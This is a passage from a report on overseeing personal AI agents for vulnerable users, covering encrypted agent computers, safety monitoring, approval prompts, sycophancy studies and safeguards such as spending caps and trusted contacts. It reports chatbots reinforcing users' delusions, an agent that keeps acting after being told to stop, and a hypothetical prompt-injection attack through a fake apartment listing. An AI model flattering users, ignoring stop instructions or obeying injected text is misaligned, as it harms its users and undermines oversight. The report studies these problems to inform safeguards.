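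At the launch, Meta also announced a stronger version for later in 2026, called Muse Confidential VM. It would encrypt the whole virtual computer, including the user's conversations, with a key that only the user holds. It relies on confidential computing, in which a part of the hardware called a trusted execution environment processes data while keeping it hidden from the machine's owner. Such systems can have flaws that undermine their privacy protections. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security audit that found several such flaws in a similar Meta system for summarising messages before it launched. Meta then fixed them all.

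In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which addresses a weakness in its safety checks for business customers with zero-data-retention agreements. Under these agreements, OpenAI doesn't keep the customers' prompts or the model's responses. Its existing checks examine each interaction separately, so they can miss a danger that develops over many steps. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop.

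Under the new system, the records stay on the customer's servers or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Software searches related interactions for suspicious patterns. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. The customer receives the full alert and can share the content to appeal or help an investigation. Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them.

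The companies' descriptions suggest the following differences in what each arrangement lets an overseer detect:

| Arrangement | What the company's staff can read | What the company could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Muse at launch | Potentially everything, though policy forbids it | Attacks on one user, and the same attack on many users |
| Muse Confidential VM (planned) | Nothing, unless the user shares it | Only what automated checks inside the encrypted computer report |
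| Private Safety Processing (for businesses) | The type and severity of an alert | Patterns across a customer's interactions, without their content |

Suppose that in one week, 300 agents read a fake apartment listing containing a prompt injection. With access to the records, an analyst could trace the resulting thefts to that page and warn everyone else who had opened it. In a confidential version of Muse, automated checks could still block the attack on each computer, but they would have to recognise it separately every time. The company could connect the cases only if each computer sent out a signal, such as a code identifying the page. Meta's announcement doesn't specify whether the confidential version would send such a signal.

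An alert containing only a category and a severity would show that something serious was happening, but not which listing was responsible. Wrong alerts would also be hard to correct, since the company couldn't examine the conversation behind them. A user would have to choose between giving up some privacy and leaving the error in place. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that encryption can support strong safety checks without routine human access, but lists appeals and incident handling among the unsolved problems. Lawyers' and doctors' records raise much the same problem, but those professions have had longer to work out who may open them.

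Private Safety Processing also doesn't help Ana at present, because it is for businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero data retention never applied to consumer plans. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* makes the more basic criticism that software the company wrote has to read the data even if employees can't. When the article appeared in August, OpenAI had neither explained how that would work nor published an independent audit.

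*Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, an essay on a private mode in Meta's chatbot, defends confidential computing while conceding that it makes human review of flagged conversations harder. The argument is stronger for a chatbot than for an agent, which can harm people outside the conversation. For an agent, a reasonable compromise would be to run the checks inside the encrypted computer, give Ana the full alerts and let her decide what to pass on. That protects her from attackers and from the agent's mistakes, but it gives other people little protection if she misuses the agent.

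### When the company earns from the agent's choices

The company that might oversee Ana's agent also has a financial interest in what the agent does. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta's new motto* that Zuckerberg expects Meta to profit from Muse over time through a planned fee on sales. Meta's main business is advertising, for which a detailed memory of someone's life would be extremely valuable. Meta says it doesn't share Muse conversations or the data in users' virtual computers with its advertising systems. For now, that separation is a matter of policy. The confidential version would add a technical safeguard, since Meta couldn't use data it couldn't read.

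Even with encryption, a company that earns fees from sales would have an incentive to make its agent ask for approval less often. Suppose the fee were 2% of a $200 purchase, or $4, and one user in ten dropped the purchase when the agent asked for approval. Each request would then cost the company an average of 40 cents in lost fees. In the earlier example with a 13.6% catch rate, a question that cost Ana 50 cents was worth asking once the possible loss exceeded about $368. If the company added its own 40 cents to that cost, the threshold would rise to about $662. Yet Ana may benefit from dropping a purchase if the request gives her time to realise that she doesn't want it.

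This shows an incentive, not misconduct, and Muse still asks before every purchase. Meta also has a commercial reason to be careful, since people won't give an agent they distrust access to their email and finances. But the word "agent" doesn't necessarily carry the obligations here that it does for a lawyer or an estate agent. *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, from the American privacy organisation EPIC, warns that the term may wrongly suggest a duty to act in the user's best interest.

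Sycophancy might also be profitable if people return to models that flatter them, though the evidence that ordinary users reward flattery is fairly weak. In three collections of human ratings that developers use to train models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preferred response was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often because the user was right. Developers' grading instructions can also encourage sycophancy. When the researchers had a model write instructions that rewarded "supportiveness", these favoured responses that validated the user's views. Training a small model on 20 such sets of instructions raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 2.95 points compared with instructions that rewarded the opposite qualities.

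Privacy makes it harder to discover whether an agent favours sellers who pay. Ana can't tell from her own purchases, and a confidential version would prevent Meta, or a regulator that demanded its records, from comparing thousands of users. Auditors could instead use test accounts, which don't involve anyone's real email. They would give many copies of the agent the same memory and request, then check whether sellers that paid a fee came up more often than equally good ones that didn't. But test accounts can't easily reproduce years of memory, so they might miss steering that depends on what the agent knows about a particular person.

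### Personalisation within common limits

Since memory can weaken both the agent's judgement and the user's, some rules shouldn't depend on what an agent has learned about one person. *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into three levels of control. Governments and international bodies would set restrictions that nobody can remove, providers would add their own within those, and users would personalise whatever remains.

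Their proposal concerns the output of language models, but it also suits agents that act. The law might forbid an agent to help with fraud, and OpenAI or Meta might require approval for every payment to a new recipient. Within those limits, Ana could choose how often her agent asks about museum bookings and whether it writes to her sister formally. What the agent learns about her could make it more cautious than the limits require, but never less. It might remember that she once sent money to the wrong account and show her the account number twice. Even after fifty quick approvals, it would still have to ask before paying a new recipient. Software outside the model would have to enforce the limits, because a model that tends to agree with its user might find reasons to ignore them.

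One objection is that such limits are paternalistic. Ana is a competent adult, and if she wants her agent to pay new tradespeople without asking, a rule designed to prevent other people's mistakes wastes her time. Requiring an agent to correct its user raises a similar worry, because many disagreements are about values and have no correct answer. For this reason, Bhattacharjee and colleagues put religious and value-based claims in a separate category.

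The objection is weaker when the limit protects someone else, such as the sister whose address is in Ana's email. It is also weaker if Ana can deliberately turn the limit off in the settings after reading a clear description of the risk. The limit then restricts what the agent may infer about her but leaves the decision with her. Kirk and colleagues wouldn't accept such an opt-out for their top level of restrictions, which are supposed to bind everyone. An opt-out also wouldn't protect someone whom a swindler was guiding through the settings.

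The other objection is that someone has to choose the limits, and every candidate has drawbacks. Companies know their products best but earn money from the actions they would be restricting. Governments are slower and disagree with one another. Asking the public doesn't produce a single answer either. In one collection that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, with ratings from visitors to an open website, people tended to prefer the more agreeable response by 23.4 percentage points even when the user's moral claim was wrong. In another, which recruited people in five countries to capture a range of values, they tended to prefer the less agreeable response by 2.3 points. The responses and instructions also differed, so the gap doesn't reflect values alone, but a company could get either result by choosing whom to ask and how.

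Publishing the limits, along with the reasons for them and the share of harmless actions they block, would at least let people argue about particular rules. For example, a one-day delay on first payments to new recipients might annoy Ana several times a year but stop her grandmother from losing a deposit to a scammer. Ana might put up with the delay if she could see how often it had prevented a theft.

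## Why user approval fails when the user is vulnerable

A one-day delay might stop Ana's grandmother from losing a deposit to a scammer, but asking for her approval probably wouldn't. User approval works only if the user can recognise a harmful action and refuse it. Tired people often fail at this, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, but most would refuse a dangerous action if they read the request properly. A vulnerable user may read the request carefully and still approve it.

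The simple rule for when to ask, p × d × L > c, also fails here. Ana's grandmother wants to send the deposit, so p, the chance that the action is unwanted, is close to zero and the agent has no reason to ask. If it asks anyway, she will say yes, so d is close to zero too. An approval request can reveal that the agent is about to do something the user doesn't want, but not that she would want something different if she knew the facts or were well.

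Almost anyone can be vulnerable at some point. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) lists children, older adults, patients and people with cognitive decline among those at higher risk, but adds that tiredness, grief, illness, stress or money trouble can temporarily weaken a person's judgement. The right oversight depends on the cause of the vulnerability and how long it lasts. Dementia is lasting and usually gets worse, while a manic episode ends, so a setting that suits a person with dementia for years could be wrong within weeks for someone who recovers from mania. Someone with good judgement may be vulnerable only because a swindler is influencing her, and that danger can begin and end with one phone call.

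### A child makes a purchase

Suppose Ana's nine-year-old son picks up her tablet and asks the agent for coins in a game. The agent finds a pack and asks, "Buy 8,000 coins for $80?" He can read the question, and to him the answer is obviously yes. He has little idea how much $80 is to his parents, and he isn't the one paying. The harness records that Ana approved the purchase, because it can identify the account that answered but not the person using it.

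Muse is only for adults, but Ana met that condition when she opened the account. A fingerprint check on every purchase would stop her son, unless the tablet also accepts a passcode that he knows.

When a teenager has their own account, the company has to work out the user's age. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a system that predicts whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 and gives them the under-18 version if it isn't confident. This protects more children, but some adults have to prove their age to get the full version. The document covers the chatbot, not agents, and gives no error rates. Even a correct estimate wouldn't tell the company what a teenager can decide alone. A sixteen-year-old can probably judge whether to buy a bus ticket, but maybe not whether to take out a subscription that renews every month.

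### A man with dementia pays a bill twice

A man with early dementia has a personal agent, which paid a roofer $900 for him on Monday. On Thursday he finds the paper invoice in the kitchen and tells the agent to pay it. The agent asks, "Send $900 to Castle Roofing?" He knows the roofer and the amount matches the invoice, so he has no reason to refuse unless he remembers Monday's payment.

The agent has a record of the first payment, so it could add "You already paid this invoice on Monday" to its approval request. This could help him, but only if he understands the message and connects it with what he is doing.

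People with cognitive impairment can't always judge whether to approve an agent's action. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 45 people aged 60 or over with mild, moderate or severe impairment. They interviewed 31 of them directly and relied on a family member or doctor for the other 14. The participants used medical chatbots, memory exercises, health apps and companion chatbots, which mostly gave advice or reminders.

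Some participants obeyed warnings they didn't understand. One woman had seen a message telling her to leave a matter to her family. "I didn't fully understand, but I stopped anyway," she said. The warning worked, but a person who obeys a warning without understanding it might also approve a request without understanding it. One caregiver said that the person in their care did whatever she was told. In other cases, caregivers answered for the user. "We basically click for him," said another caregiver. A log of approvals could therefore record a user's consent to something he never considered.

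The interviews show what can happen but not how often it happens. Meng and colleagues didn't test whether participants would approve a harmful action by an agent, so their study gives no value for d.

The agent could instead refuse to make the payment. ChatGPT agent refuses bank transfers, according to AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?* Refusing would prevent the second payment to the roofer, but also the first. Ana's grandfather would have to use his bank's website himself, which he may find harder than talking to an agent.

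### A message sent during mania

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then moved on to deeply personal matters. Over eight weeks he came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He contacted several politicians with his ideas before being admitted to a psychiatric ward.

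A personal agent could have found the address of every member of the European Parliament, written the letters and asked the man to approve them. The request could have listed all the recipients and warned him that he couldn't take the letters back. Neither would have deterred him, because he wanted the politicians to read them. A clear display of consequences, which worked best in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, helps people who would dislike the consequences if they noticed them. Seven months after he left hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job, but the letters would still have been in hundreds of inboxes.

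The software may not provide a second opinion either. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Because the study selected people who reported harm, these figures don't describe ordinary conversations.

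Newer chatbots do better with the same material. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) took 589 excerpts from the conversations of 18 such users and had newer models write the next reply to each. Delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, appeared in 86.2% of the original replies but only 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. Part of this drop comes from the choice of excerpts, since the researchers deliberately picked harmful ones. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate was only 50.3%. One version of Grok 4.20 still had a rate of 70%.

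Long conversation histories made some behaviour worse. After a user mentioned suicidal thoughts, 30.0% of replies failed to discourage self-harm. Adding 350 earlier messages raised that share to 41.1%. The effect could be larger or smaller for a personal agent, which may have months of history with its user but usually receives notes instead of whole conversations.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, points out that current evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. People may instead talk to chatbots more as they become ill. User approval is a weak check in either case, because the man would have approved the letters whatever had caused his delusion.

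### A transfer under deception or threat

Ana's grandmother has no illness that affects her judgement. She has been writing for months to the charming man who says he owns the apartment, and now she tells her agent to send him a $1,500 deposit. The agent asks, "Send $1,500 to a new recipient? You can't reverse this transfer." She already knows both facts. She doesn't know that the apartment belongs to someone else, and the agent can't tell her unless it has found out.

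A skilful swindler also prepares his victim for the app's request for approval. If he has told her that the app will warn her about new recipients and that everyone ignores the warning, seeing it may make her trust him more, because he predicted it correctly. More warnings of the same kind would give him more chances to gain her trust this way.

Coercion is different because the user may already understand the danger. Suppose a woman's partner stands beside her and tells her to have the agent transfer her savings to him. She knows the transfer will harm her, so better information would not help. She approves it because refusing would be more dangerous. If the agent asked whether she was being forced, her partner would see the question too, and he might punish her for it.

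In both cases, identity checks confirm that the right person approved the payment. They would have stopped Ana's son from buying the coins, but here the account holder is under someone else's influence.

### When the same action is riskier for one person

If the user's approval offers no protection, the agent could try to recognise when an otherwise ordinary action is dangerous for that user. Researchers have mostly tested this ability in chatbots that give advice.

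In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer questions about health and money that anyone might ask. People who worked in those fields invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. Another model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first without the user's profile and then with it.

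When the judge didn't see the user profiles, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". When it did, the same answers scored 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability but only about 3, "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users. The researchers then added up to five facts about the user to each question so that the models could adapt their answers. This raised the score for highly vulnerable users to almost 4, still a point lower than the score given without the profiles. People said they would mention largely the same facts that professionals considered most relevant, so the remaining gap probably isn't just due to users leaving out important details.

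No experts checked the model's ratings, so the exact scores are uncertain. But the drop for highly vulnerable users appeared with all three models and in both subjects. The drop suggests a problem with the confirmation tests described earlier, which check whether an agent asks before a payment. An agent could pass them without considering whether the user understands the payment or can afford it.

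More information about the user can make answers safer. *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, by Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), introduces PENGUIN, a set of 14,000 scenarios in areas such as health, relationships and money. Six models answered questions with and without a profile of the user, which could include age, job, finances, mental health and emotional state. The profile raised the average safety score from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. Some of that improvement comes from the scoring itself, because one of the three measures was how well the answer fitted the user's circumstances. The researchers also built a system that asks for the most useful facts before it answers. It needed an average of 2.7 questions and raised safety scores by up to 31.6%.

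*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how access to a user's history can also lead models to mistake a harmful request for a legitimate one. If an agent's memory were full of notes about a resistance movement and a plan to save Europe, sending a letter to several hundred politicians might look like the obvious next step.

A model that recognises a risk may still give an unsafe reply. In *GrandGuard*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 500 questions that could be risky for older people, such as how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. The share of unsafe replies ranged from 10.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.4% for GPT-4.1 mini. Yet when the researchers asked directly whether such questions were risky, most models recognised at least 60% of them. For some models, the share they recognised as risky was up to 50 percentage points higher than the share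 they answered safely.

The scoring was strict, however. To count as safe, a reply had to mention the risk linked to the person's age and avoid encouraging harm. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe replies to 43.8% of the questions but failed both requirements on only 13.6%. A fit 70-year-old might prefer some of the replies that Fan and colleagues counted as unsafe, and companies have since released newer models.

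There is less evidence about agents that act. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) and *PSG-Agent* (2025) introduced tests in which the same instruction to an agent can be safe for one user and unsafe for another. A more recent test, *P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026), uses 100 fictional people with traces of their activity in various apps. Among other things, it tests whether models can tell from a person's circumstances where an agent should stop. Affordable models of the kind that might power a personal agent got fewer than 60% of these decisions right. Across the harder parts of the test, they answered fewer than 10% of cases correctly three times in a row.

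The fictional people in these tests represent users in general, and stronger models might do better. More importantly, none of the tests involves real people. They measure what a model decides, not whether a person with dementia or in a manic episode would approve a harmful action that a real agent proposed. The direct evidence on mania and dementia comes from chatbots and advice tools, and the arguments about agents are inferences from it.

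### Detecting vulnerability

An agent could try to detect vulnerability from a person's behaviour. It sees far more than a bank does, because it reads email and remembers past conversations. Paying the same bill twice might suggest memory problems. Sleepless nights, sudden spending and letters to dozens of strangers might suggest mania. A large payment to a new online friend who wants it kept secret might suggest fraud. All of these have innocent explanations. A new parent may be awake at 3 a.m., someone starting a business may spend a lot and write to strangers, and a friend planning a surprise party may ask for secrecy.

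The agent also can't rely on a diagnosis. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at an American medical centre and found 28 patients (0.013%) whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. The true number is probably higher, since a case could be found only if a clinician had asked about chatbots and written down the answer. For 17 of the 28, this was their first psychotic episode, so an agent that watched only people with a known psychotic illness would have missed most of them.

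Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. Bergson and colleagues quote OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, puts this at 560,000 people. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of people in such a crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The table gives the results for a million users in one week, along with two higher rates of crisis for comparison:

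| Share of users in crisis | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 0.07% | 630 | 9,993 | 5.9% |

At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07%, about 94% of alarms would be wrong. To make half of them correct, the detector would have to flag only about 0.06% of healthy users, or one in 1,600. If it wrongly flagged a new random 1% of healthy users each week, about 41% of all healthy users would get at least one false alarm in a year. But the same people would probably get them repeatedly, because an unusual job or sleeping pattern would set off the detector every time. OpenAI's estimate may itself be wrong, since it counts possible signs and not diagnoses.

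A detector's accuracy therefore means little unless we know how it was tested. Fan and colleagues found that existing safety filters caught only 5.7% to 38.0% of the questions that were risky for older people. A filter they trained to do this classified 96.2% of the test questions correctly, but half of those questions were risky, as in the first row of the table. Most of a real person's requests are harmless, so a much larger share of the filter's alarms would be false in actual use.

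Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the agent does after each one. If it only holds a large payment overnight, 10,000 false alarms a week may be tolerable for the sake of 630 correct ones. If it phones a relative instead, the same detector would cause thousands of embarrassing calls. A detector can also raise alarms only for actions that the user can't undo.

Detecting vulnerability is intrusive even when the result is accurate. To look for signs of dementia, the agent has to analyse everything its user writes as a doctor might, without his having asked for it. If it stores the result, it keeps a guess about his health that he may not know about and can't easily disprove. A relative who wanted control of his money could use it against him. OpenAI uses trained reviewers as well as software to check teenagers' accounts for possible signs of serious self-harm before it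 notifies parents, so another person may read something that the teenager told only the chatbot.

Monitoring can also make people hide the signs it is meant to detect. One man in the study by Meng and colleagues said he didn't "dare to say everything" because an app had told him it was recording. A person with frightening thoughts has even more reason to keep quiet, and may stop using the agent. A coercive partner may be reading the conversation, so any visible sign that the agent suspects him could put the user in danger.

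### Independence and its risks

Keeping vulnerable people away from personal agents would protect them from these harms, but it would also deprive them of a great deal of help. Older Americans are taking up Muse for everyday tasks and for company, according to *Meta's Muse AI Is Winning Over Older Adults. Privacy Experts Are Worried* (Chow, 2026). In NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026), a retired man in Houston asks Muse to clear out his old email, and it also finds him a way to save $50. An agent could make a bigger difference to a blind person who has to book a train on a badly designed website, or to someone whose hands shake too much to fill in a form. These people may be excellent judges of what they want, and an agent makes it easier for them to act on their decisions.

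Some people with cognitive impairment benefit too. A man with mild impairment told Meng and colleagues that when he forgot where he had put his medicine, an app asked whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before, and he remembered step by step. Participants also valued tools that indicated uncertainty or referred them to a doctor. These reports describe experiences with advice tools and don't measure how much longer people could live independently. Agents might help more or less.

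Protecting users can take away their independence. One participant with mild impairment objected when a system told him to consult his family about things he could decide himself. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. Another complained that the extra steps meant to help her had become barriers, because she could have completed the tasks alone. By contrast, a man with moderate impairment said he would once have been angry to receive so little information, but it now suited him.

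People with severe impairment rarely complained. Meng and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect a reduced ability to object, yet designers could easily take it as a sign that the restrictions suited them. Their caregivers did more of the work and valued safety and control, so a company that asked only caregivers would probably conclude that stricter limits were better.

The paper also cites the dignity of risk, the idea that people with cognitive disabilities should be able to make choices and take reasonable risks like everyone else. Ana's grandfather is entitled to order the wrong soup or buy a third umbrella. Paying a $900 bill twice is more serious, but it shows only that he needs help with invoices. If his agent responded by blocking all his purchases, he would also lose the weekly grocery order, which he manages well.

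## Safeguards and second decision-makers for vulnerable users

Ana's grandfather needs a safeguard that checks his invoices but not his grocery purchases. Software could compare each invoice with his past payments, or the agent could ask Ana before paying one. She would then be a second decision-maker, meaning a person, other than the user, whose consent or attention a safeguard requires. A second decision-maker can help when the user's judgement fails, but also learns about the user's life and may gain power over it.

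### Age limits and parental controls

Muse kept its adults-only rule when it reached the UK in November 2026, GeekRadar reports. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Wallet is also for adults only. These age limits don't protect vulnerable adults, or children who, like Ana's son, use a parent's account.

ChatGPT accepts teenagers and relies on age prediction to give them the right version. An adult who gets the teenage version by mistake can correct this in the settings, but a fifteen-year-old who gets the adult version has no reason to report the mistake.

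Parents can add their own limits. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a parent and a teenager must first agree to link their accounts. The parent can then turn off individual features and set quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT. In ChatGPT Work, where agents carry out tasks, a teenager's agent can by default visit websites in a cloud browser and run code that connects to online services. A parent can turn off either ability, but turning off the code's connection leaves the browser, search and connected apps working. A parent who changes only that setting might wrongly believe that the agent can no longer go online.

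The settings include no spending limit and no way to approve individual actions. A parent can take away the browser, but can't allow the purchase of a bus ticket while refusing a subscription.

OpenAI also alerts parents to possible self-harm or disordered eating after trained reviewers check the case. The alert names the type of concern but includes none of the conversation. Alerts about disordered eating come only from ordinary chats, so a teenager who used an agent in ChatGPT Work to plan a week of near-starvation wouldn't trigger one. When it launched these controls in 2025, OpenAI was working out when to contact emergency services if a life was in danger and it couldn't reach a parent, according to its *Introducing parental controls*.

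Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. The parent is notified if the teenager does so, but can't prevent it. The controls can also fail for technical reasons. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* describes a November 2025 test in which the Family Online Safety Institute used a simulated teenager's account and found weak age checks, delays before settings took effect and problems with purchases inside chats. Those results may be out of date because OpenAI has since released a new version for teenagers, but OpenAI still warns that some changes don't take effect immediately.

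### Alerts to a trusted contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adult users name one other adult to look out for them. The contact has a week to accept. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and offers ways to start a conversation with them. A small, trained team then reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers are also concerned, the contact receives a brief message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in.

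The contact doesn't see the chat and can't block anything. The user can remove the contact at any time, even during a crisis. Self-harm is the only trigger, so the feature wouldn't have alerted anyone to the young man's letters to politicians or the deposit Ana's grandmother wanted to send.

American stockbrokers have used trusted contacts to protect customers' money since 2018. Rule 4512 of FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, requires firms to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact for each individual customer, though the customer can decline. The firm may call the contact about possible financial exploitation or the customer's health, or to find out whether someone holds a power of attorney. Being named doesn't allow the contact to trade or withdraw money.

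A personal agent could copy this arrangement, using a first large payment to a new recipient as the trigger. Software can recognise such a payment much more easily than a state of mind. However, the contact would get more alerts about harmless payments, and each alert would reveal something about the user's finances.

### Spending caps and waiting periods

A spending cap doesn't require a second person or a guess about the user's health. Software adds up the payments, blocks any that would exceed the cap, and tells the user why. The cap should apply to a total, such as $500 a week, because a scammer can get around a cap on single payments by asking for several smaller ones. A scammer can also persuade the user to raise the cap. Monzo, a British bank, deals with a similar problem by making customers wait at least 48 hours before they can lift a block they have placed on gambling payments.

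The caps on personal agents serve a different purpose. Muse's single-use virtual card stops a shop from charging more than the user approved, but it doesn't restrain the user. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects people to eventually set limits for Dots on spending, categories or time periods. Those limits would let the agent buy more without asking. They could protect a vulnerable user only if they were also hard to change quickly.

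A waiting period leaves the decision with the user but delays its effect. Both the US and the UK let financial firms delay suspicious payments:

| | US brokerage accounts (FINRA Rule 2165) | UK bank payments (rules in force since October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | People aged 65 or over, and adults whose impairment appears to leave them unable to protect their own interests | Anyone |
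| Ground for delay | A reasonable belief that someone is exploiting the customer financially, or will try to | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer |
| Longest delay | 15 business days, or up to 55 after an internal review and a report to the authorities | Until the end of the fourth business day after the order |
| Notice | Within two business days, to everyone authorised on the account and the trusted contact, except anyone the firm suspects | By the end of the next business day, with reasons |

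Both sets of rules allow a delay but don't require one. The British rules also make the bank cover any interest or charges the customer incurs because of the delay, so the bank has a reason not to delay payments carelessly.

There is some evidence that such powers help. The economists Bruce Carlin, Tarik Umar and Hanyi Yi compared US states before and after the states let financial professionals delay suspicious withdrawals, and estimated that the laws reduced suspected financial abuse of older people by about 4–6%. They relied on firms' reports to the US Treasury, so they couldn't count abuse that nobody noticed. Many of the laws also required firms to report their suspicions, so the delays may not explain the whole reduction. The effect is modest, but a delay does little harm when the payment isn't urgent.

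### Second approvers and supported decisions

A second approver has more power than a trusted contact, because the action can't go ahead until the approver agrees. Ana's grandfather could choose to have her approve every invoice above $200. His agent would tell him, "I've asked Ana to look at this one," and she would see that he had paid Castle Roofing on Monday.

This arrangement fails if Ana is on a plane when the heating bill is due. Approval fatigue can affect her too, and then her grandfather has lost some of his privacy for very little protection. So it makes sense to use a second approver for only a few kinds of action, with a deadline after which the agent sends the request to somebody else.

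Supported decision-making leaves the final decision with the user. A disabled person chooses people to explain the options, talk through the consequences and help communicate the decision. Ana could phone her grandfather about the invoice, look at Monday's payment with him and ask what he wants to do. The agent could help by showing the invoice next to the bank record and using simpler words. If he understood that he had already paid, he would almost certainly choose not to pay again.

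Most evaluations of supported decision-making have been small pilots. Participants often said they felt more confident and more in control, but the pilots can't show whether support prevents financial exploitation. Supporters also need to know when to stop helping. In the study by Meng and colleagues, the caregivers who answered for the user may well have started by explaining what the buttons did.

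### Limits set before a crisis

Someone who has had several manic episodes may know what he does during them. While he is well, he could tell his agent to get his sister's agreement before writing to more than ten people at once or spending more than $500 in a day. If he later tried to write to several hundred politicians without her agreement, the agent would refuse and show him the rule in his own words, with the date he wrote it. He might accept a limit he set himself more easily than one set by a company.

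It is hard to decide how he should be able to change the rule. If he can delete it immediately, it won't protect him during an episode. A 48-hour wait may not be enough either, since the delusions of the man who wrote to politicians developed over eight weeks. But an eight-week wait would keep the rule in force for a healthy person who had changed his mind. One compromise would let him remove the rule immediately if his sister agrees, and after two weeks otherwise.

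OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let people set preferences for what their dots do. A limit meant to hold during a crisis would also need a delay before the user could relax it.

There is some evidence from psychiatry that planning ahead helps. Patients can write advance statements about the treatment they want if they become too ill to decide. In a 2016 meta-analysis of randomised trials, de Jong and colleagues found that these statements reduced the risk of compulsory admission to hospital by about 23%. Nobody has tested whether similar limits on an agent would prevent harmful messages or purchases. Such limits also can't help in a crisis that nobody foresaw. The man who wrote to politicians, for example, would have had no reason to set them because he had no history of mental illness.

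### When the assistant refuses

An agent's refusal depends on the request itself. The company sets these refusals in advance, usually through training, and the agent should tell the user why it refused. Refusing a whole type of action, as ChatGPT agent does with bank transfers, is reliable but crude.

Other companies can refuse to deal with the agent. Constantin reports that the financial companies Schwab and JPMorgan are blocking AI agents. Blocking agents keeps a deceived customer from emptying an account through one, but it also shuts out someone whose hands shake too much to use the bank's website.

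OpenAI has a more flexible approach to requests that a user might regret. In October 2026 it revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm among its core values. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about someone who wants to send an angry email. The model may point out consequences the person has overlooked and help them reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Mowshowitz sums up the position as warning people about a foolish choice and then letting them make it.

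That suits an angry email better than a letter written during a manic episode. The model could suggest waiting until Friday, but if the man insisted, a model following this passage alone would lean towards sending the letters. In *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, OpenAI tells the model to take extra care with teenagers around dangerous activities and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

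### What the products offer now

Some of these safeguards already exist in consumer products, but few of them cover both conversations and actions:

| Safeguard | Where it exists | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Age limit | Muse, and purchases through ChatGPT Wallet | All use of Muse, but only payments in Wallet |
| Age prediction | ChatGPT | Which version of ChatGPT the user gets |
| Parental controls | ChatGPT, including ChatGPT Work | Conversations and some agent features, but not single actions |
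| Trusted contact | ChatGPT, for adults | Conversations about self-harm |
| Spending cap | Muse's virtual card; planned for Dots | Payments, but within what the user approves |
| Waiting period for payments | None described by OpenAI or Meta | |
| Second approver | None described by OpenAI or Meta | |
| Limits set in advance | Custom Rules in Dots, permissions in Muse | Actions, but not specifically crises |
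| Refusal | All of them, for some requests | Conversations and actions |

In 2025 Google began to let children under 13 use Gemini through Family Link, its parental control service, which lets parents switch Gemini off. Anthropic required Claude's users to be at least 18. Claude's settings can block individual tools, but the account holder can unblock them.

The features that involve another person therefore mostly cover conversations, while requests to confirm a payment go only to the account holder. Ana's grandmother could arrange for someone to be told if she talked about suicide, but not if she was about to send her savings to a stranger.

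### Protection and the right to be unwise

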